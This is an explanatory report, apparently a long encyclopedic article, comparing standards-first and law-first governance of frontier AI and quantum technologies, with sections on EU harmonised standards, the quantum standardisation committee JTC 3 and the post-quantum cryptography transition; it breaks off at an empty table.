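# Technical standards before binding law? Governing frontier AI and quantum technologies

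## Technical standards, binding law and why their order matters

A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test or manage something. Experts agree on it in a standards body, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. Binding law consists of rules that a legislature or an authorised regulator makes and backs with legal penalties. For many products, from lifts to medical devices, the law sets out what the product must achieve and a standard gives the engineering detail. A new technology may have neither, and governments then have to decide which to write first.

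That decision is now open for frontier AI and for quantum technologies, which stand at very different points of development.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, images and computer code, and a single model can write, program, answer questions or carry out long tasks with software tools. In late 2026 these models are in mass commercial use, and the leading companies replace them within months. Methods for testing and controlling them are less mature than the models.

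Quantum technologies exploit the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light. A quantum computer stores information in quantum bits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. For a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers, it would need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Companies rent out early quantum computers over the internet, but errors still limit them, and no publicly known machine can break the encryption that protects internet traffic. Quantum communication sends information in quantum states of light, mainly to let two parties share a secret key and detect an eavesdropper. Vendors sell the equipment and several countries run networks, but the signal fades over distance, and repeaters to extend its range are still experimental. Quantum sensing, which measures time, gravity or magnetic fields, is the most mature of the three.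 Navigation satellites have carried atomic clocks for decades, while some newer sensors are still in field trials.

### Who writes technical standards, and how

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops standards in most fields, and its members are national standards bodies, one per country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same work for electrical and electronic technology, and the two run a joint committee on information technology whose work includes AI. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, develops standards through its own process, which is open to individuals and companies. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that publishes standards for government computer systems and voluntary guidance for everyone else.

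Procedures vary, but the AI Standards Hub, in *Standards at a glance*, describes six stages common to all of these processes, beginning with a proposal. At ISO, the national bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on whether the work is needed, and a minimum number of them must nominate experts. A working group of those experts writes a first draft. The committee comments on it, usually in a separate ballot, and the national bodies then vote on a fuller text, the Draft International Standard. According to an ISO planning guide, this draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote yes and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Consensus here does not require unanimity, only that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a point of substance.

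ISO's default track takes up to 36 months, with the first 24 spent reaching the Draft International Standard, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Standards Norway. Translating that draft takes eight weeks, and voting on it takes another twelve. The total wait is somewhat longer because ISO starts counting only after members have approved the project.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

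The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is to cite it in law. Guillaume Roty, who heads the European Commission's standards policy unit, told a March 2026 hearing that EU law can do this by referring directly to the standard, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's summary, *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026). Legislators can also cite a standard without making it mandatory but give a legal advantage to firms that follow it.

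Standards can also gain force without new legislation. A government can refuse to buy products that do not meet a standard, which comes close to obliging suppliers that depend on public contracts to comply. Private buyers and insurers can write the same condition into their contracts. In a liability case, a court deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care can use a recognised standard as evidence of what careful manufacturers do. Following the standard does not guarantee that a manufacturer will win, but one that ignored it will have to explain why.

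World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A standard agreed early can therefore shape laws drafted later.

### The EU's New Legislative Framework

The EU has the most elaborate system for combining technical standards with binding law. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the New Legislative Framework of 2008 supplies model provisions for EU product laws. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows this model for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or as safety components of regulated products. The procedure has six steps.

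1. The legislature sets essential requirements. These are stated as aims: a high-risk AI system, for instance, must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight.
2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The request identifies the legal requirements that the standards should cover. A European standard adopted on such a request is a harmonised standard, in the definition given by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012).
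3. The standards bodies draft the text. Commission officials attend the meetings on AI standards as observers but do not write, according to the European Commission, and outside consultants check harmonised drafts against the law.
4. The Commission reviews the published standard. A document that contains only guidance and recommendations fails at this point, as the Commission's research service notes in the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, because a product has to be able to meet a requirement or miss it.
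5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Since December 2018 it has done so by a formal European Commission implementing decision.
6. Products that follow the cited standard gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it.

A manufacturer may still ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in some other way, but it then carries the burden of proof itself.

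CEN and CENELEC argue that this division of labour suits fast-moving technology because legislators set the aims, while experts supply the detail and can revise it every five years without reopening the law. However, the Commission found in its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) that most harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal were more than five years old and that the system struggled to deliver in emerging technologies. Age alone does not prove neglect, since a review can confirm that an old standard is still sound, but the finding counts against assuming that standards stay current merely because they are easier to amend than statutes.

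People also disagree about who should write texts with this much legal weight. At the March 2026 hearing, Guido De Jongh of the European Trade Union Confederation objected that standards bodies charge participation fees and that businesses have historically developed standards for their own needs, not social or ethical ones. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum wanted an accountable public body to take over harmonised standards altogether. Industry groups prefer to keep the present system, and BusinessEurope stressed the value of its link to ISO. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in free access to them. According to the National Board of Trade Sweden's *Uncertainty in Standardisation* (2025), that ruling has unsettled a financing model that relies on selling copyrighted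 texts. AI has made the question more pressing, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), pressed the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

### How long a harmonised standard takes

Members of the European Parliament heard in March 2026 that a European standard takes eight years on average. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) disputes the figure, pointing to the Commission's own average of 6.1 years from request to citation. Their longer paper, *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, divides the time as follows.

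| Phase | Responsible | Average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years |
| Drafting, for texts written in Europe | CEN and CENELEC, with consultants' checks | 3.1 years |
| Drafting, for texts based on ISO or IEC work | CEN and CENELEC, with consultants' checks | 4.4 years |
| Submission and citation | CEN, CENELEC and Commission | 1.2 years |

European standards with no link to a law take only 2.6 to 2.7 years to draft. CEN and CENELEC conclude that the extra checks for harmonised standards are the main cause of delay. They are an interested party, and the comparison cannot prove this, because a standard that interprets a law may be harder to agree on. The Commission lists several causes, including recurrent quality problems in the drafts, procedural hurdles and the controls it introduced after the court rulings.

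In these figures, starting from international work makes almost no difference to drafting time for an ordinary European standard but adds more than a year for a harmonised one. An existing international standard therefore does not fit easily with a law written afterwards. In AI, for example, the Joint Research Centre observes that existing international standards tend to deal with risks to the organisation using the system, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to individuals' health, safety and rights.

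The Commission wants to bring the average down to four years. On 6 October 2026 it proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would set clearer deadlines, let firms use interim documents while a full standard is being prepared, and give outside standards organisations a role in urgent or highly specialised work (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The proposal would also clarify the use of common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver. Industry has resisted these. Ashton describes a June 2026 political deal on other product laws that lets the Commission adopt common specifications without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort, and limits this power to 48 months. Four years is the Commission's estimate, and Parliament and the Council,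 which represents the member states, have yet to examine the proposal (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The choice of whether standards or law should come first involves a problem that David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, a society must know what they are and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its social effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and later writers call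 it the Collingridge dilemma.

The late half of the dilemma is as much political as technical. Companies, workers and users come to depend on a technology and, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, then obstruct controls that would threaten it. Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, and instead wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong.

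The pacing problem is the related but simpler idea that technology changes faster than the law does. The European record gives little support to the argument, often drawn from it, that standards are preferable because experts move faster than parliaments. The AI Act took about three years and four months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. That is close to the average time for drafting a harmonised standard, and little more than half of the 6.1 years for the full process. Standards outside the harmonised system are quicker, at two and a half years, but that is still long compared with the life of a frontier AI model.

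### Three possible orders

Under a standards-first approach, experts agree on international technical standards and legislators later base binding law on them. Supporters expect the resulting law to be better informed. The drawback is a period without enforceable duties, during which early technical choices may become hard to change and committee members, many of them from industry, may decide questions that are not technical.

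Under a law-first approach, the legislature sets the duties and standards bodies work out the details later. The public gets enforceable protection sooner, at least formally, but firms may face duties before anyone has agreed how to meet them, as happened when the AI Act's standards were delayed.

Legislators and standards bodies can also work in parallel, each adjusting to the other. This saves time if it goes well, but the experts drafting the standards have to work from a legal text that is still changing. Real cases often don't fit a single order. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, well before the Act's adoption, but the legislature still fixed the duties before the standards were ready.

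Three other instruments can make the choice less stark. An impact assessment is a structured study, usually done before deployment, of whom a system may affect and how those responsible will reduce harm. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and guidance, sometimes with relaxed rules. Adaptive law has built-in means of revision, such as adjustable thresholds, delegated powers, review dates or expiry dates. Impact assessments and sandboxes are meant to help people learn about effects while change is still easy, and adaptive law is meant to keep change easy for longer.

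## The proposal to govern quantum technologies by standards first

*Quantum technology governance: A standards-first approach*, a policy article published in the journal *Science* in August 2025, makes the fullest case for putting standards ahead of law. It is by four legal and policy scholars: Mateo Aboy of Cambridge, Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard and Mauritz Kop of Stanford. Gasser explained the reasoning in a TUM interview, *Technology standards currently offer a greater chance of success than regulation* (2025), and the trade publication The Quantum Insider covered the article at length in *Researchers Promote Global Standards Over Regulation* (2025).

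### Four premises and a concession

The argument for setting standards first is that most quantum applications are not yet commercial and their risks are still theoretical, so a legislature that acted now would have to guess what to regulate. Engineers can already agree on terms, test methods and interfaces because, in the authors' words, "most issues are technical rather than tied to specific real-world applications". This argument fits quantum computing better than the rest of the field, where vendors already sell atomic clocks and quantum key distribution equipment, and a regulator can find out who buys them and why.

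The second premise is that standards bodies can revise standards faster than parliaments can revise statutes. That is plausible, but writing a first standard may take at least as long as passing a law.

Third, Gasser argues that rival states can agree on standards even when they can agree on little else. Experts from China, the United States and Europe already sit on the same ISO, IEC and IEEE committees, and they can agree on a test method without a treaty.

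Finally, later law can build on the standards, and regulators can accept certificates from independent auditors. Gasser contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, for which experts must now develop standards "feverishly". The contrast suggests that law is hard to follow without standards, but it does not show that companies will behave responsibly under standards without law. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to follow the IEEE's Wi-Fi standards, one of Gasser's precedents, because they lose customers if their devices cannot connect to others. A company that skips a safeguard for third parties may lose nothing, unless its buyers or the law require that safeguard.

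The authors concede that standards will not be enough. They want legislators to draw red lines once applications are easier to foresee, above all for high-risk uses such as quantum-enhanced surveillance and military systems. They also accept that dominant companies can skew a standard in their own favour or lock an industry into one design, and Gasser grants that criticism of the committees' legitimacy has some merit. The timing of the switch to law remains vague. Gasser would wait until applications are "more clearly foreseeable", while The Quantum Insider describes targeted regulation as the step to take once real-world deployments begin. By the second test, legislators could already start regulating quantum sensing and key distribution, since both are in use.

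### Certifying the company instead of the product

The main practical proposal from Aboy and his co-authors is for ISO and IEC to write a standard for a Quantum Technology Quality Management System (QT-QMS). A quality management system is an organisation's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what it makes. The standard would cover ethical, legal and social questions as well as technical ones such as stability and security.

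A company that wanted a certificate would write procedures for each stage of a product's life, from development to deployment, and keep records to prove that its staff follow them. An independent, accredited body would then audit the company against the standard. Gasser's example of such a body is TÜV, the German inspection and certification group. The auditor would certify the company's management system, not any particular computer or sensor. A maker of gravity sensors, for instance, might have to document how it decides whether a buyer is likely to misuse them, but the auditor would not measure how well the sensors work.

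The model comes from medical devices, where ISO 13485 sets requirements for developers' quality management systems. The British health service tells developers in its guide, *Creating and maintaining quality management systems for medical devices*, to read the standard and then book an audit with an approved body. A research institute at King's College London did this for a system that covers its work from proof-of-concept research to the first studies in patients. The British Standards Institution (BSI) certified the system after an audit whose second phase included four days of examining processes and procedures. The method can therefore apply to research long before there is a product to sell, and much of quantum technology is still at that stage.

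Manufacturers use ISO 13485 to help demonstrate compliance in both the United States and the EU, and the authors hope that a quantum standard could do the same. But medical devices are an awkward precedent for a standards-first approach because the law came first. The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration broad powers over devices in 1976, and the EU adopted its main device directive in 1993. ISO published the first edition of ISO 13485 in 1996. Companies wanted the certificate because they already had legal duties to meet. Demand for a quantum certificate would have to come from customers, investors or public buyers instead.

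The QT-QMS could draw on existing management standards. ISO 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, ISO 27005 gives guidance on assessing information security risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to organisations that develop or use AI. A quantum company with an ISO 27001 certificate could reuse many of its existing procedures, such as those for controlling access and handling incidents. One that combines quantum computing with AI could also reuse the risk and impact assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The new standard would need to add only what is specific to quantum technology.

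That addition depends partly on measurements that do not exist yet. *Quantum Computing Standardization and Regulation*, an overview of the field, notes that experts still disagree about how to measure a quantum computer's performance.

*Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization* (2026) therefore proposes a fixed sequence. National measurement institutes, working together through a group called NMI-Q, would first establish reliable measurement and test methods. International committees would then turn these into standards, and testing and certification schemes would come last. *Quality Assurance Infrastructure Version 1.0*, from EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes, likewise says certification should be based on measurement. If companies adopted a quality management system before the tests were agreed, auditors could confirm that a company tests its devices but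 could not judge whether the tests are good.

### What the international committee has produced

ISO and IEC set up their joint committee on quantum technologies, JTC 3, in January 2024, and it first met in Seoul that May. The Swedish delegate Li (2025) reports in *ISO/IEC JTC 3 plenary meeting in Copenhagen 11-14 November 2025* that the plenary drew 155 participants from 24 countries. ITnation's *Insights from the IEC/ISO JTC 3 Quantum Standardization Meeting* (2025) lists the drafts discussed there. The committee approved further projects at its next meeting, in Jinan, China, according to *我国在量子技术国际标准领域取得新进展* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. The table combines the three accounts.

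| Stage | Subject | Type of content |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024, revision approved in 2025 | Quantum computing (ISO/IEC 4879) | Vocabulary |
| Draft in late 2025 | Quantum technologies in general; quantum photonics | Vocabularies and quantities |
| Draft in late 2025 | Gravity sensors that use free-falling cold atoms | Performance evaluation and test methods |
| Draft in late 2025 | Light sources for quantum devices | Measurement method |
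| Draft in late 2025 | Quantum computing | Introductory technical report |
| Technical reports registered or in progress in late 2025 | Computing supply chain, benchmarking, communication media, random number generators | Surveys and overviews |
| Approved in Jinan in 2026 | Sources of quantum randomness; single-photon devices | Overviews of test and measurement methods |

By August 2026 ISO and IEC had published three quantum standards between them. The 2024 vocabulary began in an older working group that JTC 3 absorbed, so it is not entirely the new committee's work. JTC 3 agreed to revise that vocabulary about eighteen months after publication, which is some evidence that experts can revisit a standard quickly. A quantum computing vocabulary was still in preparation the following August.

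Nothing in the table prohibits companies from doing anything, and none of the listed projects is a quality management system. If ISO approved a QT-QMS project in early 2027 and used its default track, the standard would appear around 2030.

The record on cooperation between rivals is better. China, the United States and Canada jointly lead the new project on single-photon devices. China also led all three published standards and is leading five more. In July 2026 its industry ministry set up a national committee to write China's own quantum standards, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee on quantum information standardization* (2026). The committee would make it easier for China to produce a separate set of standards if international talks stalled, but many countries have a national committee, so having one is not a sign of a split.

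### Kop's two-pillar design for a European Quantum Act

In September 2025, a month after the *Science* article, its co-author Kop called for binding law without waiting for the standards. He set out the plan in a long paper, *Towards a European Quantum Act*, and in a brief with Tracey Forrest of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their brief, *A Strategic Framework for the European Quantum Act* (2025), addressed the Commission, which proposed its own Quantum Act in 2026. Kop had already outlined an EU act based on the New Legislative Framework in a May 2025 essay, *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*.

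The first pillar is regulation. The act would sort quantum applications into tiers by risk and, following the model of the AI Act, prohibit some uses and attach obligations to high-risk ones. Regulatory sandboxes would let companies experiment. The act would also require that the QT-QMS be created, as the basis for a CE mark on high-risk applications. With this mark, a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law.

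The second pillar is industrial policy modelled on the European and US Chips Acts, which subsidise semiconductor production. It would fund a high-risk research agency similar to the US defence research agency DARPA, secure supplies of critical minerals and help laboratories bring inventions to market. A new Office of Quantum Technology Assessment would support both pillars by assessing risks, coordinating the standards work, monitoring supply chains and advising on export controls. Kop based it on the former Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress.

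Kop still describes the plan as standards-first and presents standards as a tool that precedes and supports regulation. But in the *Science* article, companies adopt the standards voluntarily and legislators wait until uses are clearer, whereas Kop's act would commit the EU to prohibitions, risk tiers and a mandatory framework while uses remain unclear. Kop justifies this with the precautionary principle and with a metaphor, the "quantum event horizon", for the point beyond which intervention becomes far more difficult. The difficulty of intervening late is one half of Collingridge's dilemma, and it counts against the article's advice to wait.

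The two texts also differ about China. Gasser presents standards as common ground for China, the United States and Europe, while Kop and Forrest want European standards bodies to work closely with NIST to stop China from setting the world's standards in practice. It is hard to pursue both aims in the same committee, particularly one where China leads so many projects.

If the EU imposed duties before anyone had written the QT-QMS, companies would be in the position that Gasser criticises in the AI Act. Kop's modular structure would let legislators avoid this by adopting the act but bringing the high-risk duties into force only when the standard was ready. The CE mark poses a further difficulty because it applies to a product, whereas QT-QMS certification applies to a company. EU law lets some manufacturers rely on an audited quality system, but their products must still meet essential requirements,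 and somebody would have to write those for quantum applications that hardly exist.

### Evidence from inside the committees

*Scale Quantum, not bureaucracy* (Terzis, ten Oever and van Hoboken, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether quantum technologies are ready for standards. Petros Terzis joined JTC 3 and its European counterpart, JTC 22, as a delegate of the Dutch standards body, and over a year attended seven online meetings and three plenaries, in Turin, Malta and Seoul. The researchers also studied committee documents and interviewed nine participants from large and small technology companies, science and the standards profession.

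Several interviewees thought standardization had started too early. One scientist expected an overly detailed technical report to be irrelevant within a year. An expert with a Big Tech background said useful products were five to ten years away and asked, "How about we start standardizing time travel?" The European committee's record supports this view. CEN and CENELEC began their joint quantum work in June 2020, but JTC 22 did not adopt its first document, a technical report on the layers of a quantum computer, until October 2025. The paper attributes much of the activity to public funding and states' fear of falling behind, and finds little market demand.

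No large technology company took part in JTC 22, and those in the US delegation to JTC 3 tended to send standards specialists while their quantum scientists kept working on the machines. The companies' limited involvement matters for the standards-first plan because they sell online access to quantum computers through software interfaces they design themselves. If customers build on those interfaces, the interfaces become the standard in practice, even if a committee later publishes a different one.

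Terzis and colleagues also complicate the claim that standards bring rivals together. They observed plenty of friction, including a dispute between European and US delegates over where European work should appear on the agenda, but concluded that the geopolitical stakes were modest because there was little industry to compete over. They expect the arrangement to continue while the stakes stay low. Cooperation on vocabulary today is therefore weak evidence that the same states would agree on limits to military or surveillance uses.

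Nine interviews are too few to show what the whole field thinks, and the authors acknowledge that they saw only some of the working groups. JTC 3 had two active projects when they described it, far fewer than it has now. The absence of the big companies is a more reliable finding than the interviewees' forecasts, because Terzis could observe it directly.

### The risk of fixing a design too early

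Engineers are still trying several ways of building a quantum computer, including superconducting circuits, trapped ions and particles of light. A standard written around one of them could steer money and customers away from a better design. The US delegation to JTC 3 has pressed this objection hardest. It came to the committee's second meeting, in Edinburgh, with the slogan that gave the ethnography its title. NIST has been developing a "Standardization Readiness Level" to make experts consider whether to write a standard at all.

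Supporters can reply that the danger depends on what is standardised. *Systematic benchmarking of quantum computers* (2025) recommends matching the subject of a standard to the maturity of the technology, and standardising products only after someone has demonstrated their performance. The research institute SRI, in *A thousand qubits in bloom, now let's scale*, expects standards to emerge layer by layer, in areas such as control electronics and cooling interfaces, without the field having to choose a winning technology. JTC 3's programme of vocabularies and measurement methods largely follows this advice. Even Big Tech participants were willing to work on definitions and metrics. A quality management system would also leave a company free to choose its design.

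Less technical documents can still carry assumptions about a technology's future. Terzis and colleagues cite a project on combining quantum and ordinary computers, which assumes that a quantum computer is useful when it speeds up an ordinary computer's work. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) points out that certification also creates fixed expenses, which weigh most on small companies. A shared test facility can be a less rigid way to produce information about a new device.

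Other critics would build governance around the uncertainty. Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, treat uncertainty as something governance can use, which favours updating risk assessments as evidence arrives. The Brussels think tank ECIPE similarly wants the EU to review and adjust its rules regularly instead of prescribing how the technology should develop. On this view, choosing between a standard and a statute matters less than deciding who monitors the technology and what they can do when the risks change.

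A QT-QMS could cover part of this, since certified companies would have to keep their risk assessments up to date and auditors would return to check. But the company would assess its own risks, and a voluntary certificate gives no public authority the power to act on the results. Under Kop's proposal for an assessment office, a public body would do the monitoring, although it too would need legal powers to obtain information that companies preferred to keep private.

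*Governing the Rule Space* suggests tying a standard's legal force to the maturity of the technology. Early on, governments would favour vocabularies, measurement methods and interfaces that are easy to replace. Stricter requirements would take effect as use and risk grew. This would give the standards-first plan a trigger for stricter rules, which it now lacks. But someone independent would have to judge when a technology has matured, because companies facing the stricter requirements would have an incentive to argue that it had not.

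## Post-quantum cryptography: standards first, deadlines afterwards

Post-quantum cryptography has gone further from standard to binding requirement than any other quantum-related case. It consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attack by quantum computers. NIST chose the methods through a public competition and published the first three standards in August 2024. Governments have set deadlines for using them. In June 2026, a US presidential order set dates by which the most sensitive federal systems must do so. Standards for quantum machines themselves are still mostly vocabularies and test methods.

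### What a quantum computer would break

Internet security depends on public-key cryptography, in which each party publishes one key and keeps a related key secret. It is used for key establishment, in which two computers that have never been in contact agree on a shared secret for encrypting their messages, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. In RSA, the oldest widely used method, the public key contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key, but the product usually has at least 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen number of that size in a useful time.

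The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could find the two primes that multiply to give a large number N. His method picks a number a smaller than N and divides a, a², a³ and so on by N. The remainders repeat after r steps. If r is even, N and a^(r/2) − 1 usually share a factor, which is one of the primes. With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r is 4. Then 7² − 1 is 48, and the largest factor that 48 and 15 share is 3. Finding r is hard when N is large, but a quantum computer can process many powers of a in superposition and use interference between them to reveal it.

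Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA, relies on a different mathematical problem, but a variant of Shor's algorithm can solve that one too. Ciphers that use the same key on both sides, such as AES, are much less vulnerable. NIST will continue to approve those with at least 128 bits of security, according to slides by its cryptographer Regenscheid (2026).

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already doing this, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Replacing digital signatures is less urgent because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. The exception is long-lived equipment whose signature check cannot be updated, such as some satellites and industrial controllers.

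### Mosca's inequality and the missing number

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break it. If x + y > z, some data will be readable while it still needs to be secret.

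Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years (x), needs 8 years to migrate (y), and faces a capable machine in 12 years (z). Since x + y exceeds z by 6, the hospital has up to 6 years of exposure. The last records it sends under the old encryption, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, but anyone who copied them can read them from year 12. Records sent today are safe because they need protection only until year 10. Records sent after year 2 will still need protection when the machine arrives, so the hospital can avoid exposure only by finishing its migration by year 2.

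Of the three numbers, z is the least certain. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048, the common version with a 2,048-bit N, would take 20 million physical quantum bits running for eight hours. Gidney, who works at Google, lowered this in May 2025 to fewer than a million running for less than a week. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design that would need fewer than 100,000 because it corrects errors more compactly. The estimate fell by a factor of 200 in seven years through better algorithms and error correction alone. But these are designs on paper, and they assume low error rates across a far larger machine than anyone has built.

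The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most industry experts expect a capable quantum computer, possibly as soon as the 2030s. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) also stresses that forecasts vary widely. Some companies expect one earlier, and Microsoft is among those warning that it could appear within five years, according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026).

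### NIST's competition, 2016 to 2024

NIST asked for proposals in 2016, when z looked comfortably large. It had already chosen AES and the SHA-3 hash function through open competitions. Each entrant had to supply a full specification, working software and an analysis of known attacks. NIST put security first, then speed and the size of keys and messages, and then practical qualities such as simplicity and resistance to careless implementation.

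Nobody can prove that a method of this kind is unbreakable, so NIST defined five security categories by comparison. A method in the lowest category had to be at least as hard to break as finding a 128-bit AES key by exhaustive search, and one in the highest as hard as finding a 256-bit key. Attackers could then show that an entry failed by finding an attack that needed less computation than its category required.

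Quijano-Nguyen, writing for the chipmaker Intel, counts 82 candidates submitted by teams from around the world. NIST accepted 69 as complete and published them so that anyone could try to break them. The account of the later stages draws on NIST's records and Security Boulevard's *NIST Releases Post Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024).

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First round opens | 69 candidates |
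| January 2019 | Second round | 26 candidates |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First selection | 4 chosen, 4 others kept for more study |
| August 2023 | Drafts for comment | 3 draft standards |
| August 2024 | Publication | FIPS 203, 204 and 205 |
| March 2025 | Further selection | HQC chosen as a second method of key establishment |

Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 203 covers key establishment, and FIPS 204 and 205 cover signatures. FIPS 203 and 204 rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In simplified form, a secret list of numbers s is multiplied by a public table A, small random errors e are added, and the result, b = As + e, is published. School algebra could recover s from A and b if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it when there are, even on a quantum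 computer. FIPS 205 relies on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades, but its signatures are larger and slower to make.

That variety is deliberate, because a fast way to solve lattice problems could make FIPS 203 and 204 fail together. HQC relies on error-correcting codes and would replace FIPS 203 in that case, although NIST said when it chose HQC that the standard would not be finished until about 2027. A fourth algorithm from the 2022 selection, FALCON, is still in development as FIPS 206, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process*. NIST is also running a second contest for more signature methods, and NIST's *Publications* includes a May 2026 report on the contest's second round.

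The new methods require more resources. In Regenscheid's comparison, a signature under the smallest version of FIPS 204 takes 2,420 bytes, against 384 for RSA with a 3,072-bit key. A laptop can easily handle the larger signatures, but a smart card or a busy network protocol may not be able to.

The competition took more than seven and a half years, longer than the 6.1-year average for a European harmonised standard. On this record, experts working without a legislature's deadline aren't especially quick. But they used the time to attack each other's designs, and some of the most important results came late.

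### What public testing caught

Rainbow was one of NIST's three finalists for signatures. Its designers had published the basic scheme in 2005, and it had passed two rounds of review and was well into the third. In February 2022, Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, announced an attack that could recover the secret key for the lowest security category in about 53 hours on a laptop. NIST dropped Rainbow that July.

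SIKE lasted a little longer. It offered very small keys, and in July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. In SIKE, the secret was a path between elliptic curves, and the two parties published some extra information so that they could reach the same result. Castryck and Decru used that information, along with a theorem from 1997, to reconstruct the path. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

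Both attacks ran on ordinary computers. If NIST had standardised its finalists in 2020, governments might have ordered agencies to replace RSA with something weaker. The standards that survived may also have weaknesses that nobody has found yet, since skilled reviewers missed the one in SIKE for more than a decade after its underlying design was published.

Researchers also tested claimed attacks in public. In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten the lattice problems behind FIPS 203 and 204. Other researchers found an error in it within eight days, and NIST published the standards that August.

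One precaution, called a hybrid, is to combine an old and a new method so that an attacker must break both. When NIST issued a draft transition plan in November 2024, readers disagreed about whether its ban on elliptic curves would also cover hybrids that contained them. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein asked on NIST's public forum for clarification (Bernstein, 2024, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). The final plan of October 2026 gives hybrid key exchange a route to official validation, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

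### How the standards became duties

The US government set its goal before it had the standards. A presidential memorandum of May 2022 made 2035 the target for federal systems (Mabey, 2024, *NIST’s Urgent Call*). That December, Congress passed the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which told agencies to list their vulnerable systems. The Act also required the White House budget office (OMB) to issue instructions for migration within a year of NIST's standards. Congress thus committed the government to migrate without having to guess which algorithms would survive.

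NIST published the standards in August 2024, so OMB's instructions were due in August 2025. They came about ten months late, in a memorandum issued on 24 June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*.

Two days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026). It directs OMB to require agencies to move their "high value assets" and "high impact systems" to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order also gives regulators 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose a rule requiring certain government contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

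National security systems follow a separate NSA schedule, CNSA 2.0, which Axelspire's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* summarises. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's own plan for retiring the old algorithms. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate them after 2030, when agencies may still use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes in 2030, but Ivezic notes that the final version covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size.

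| Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
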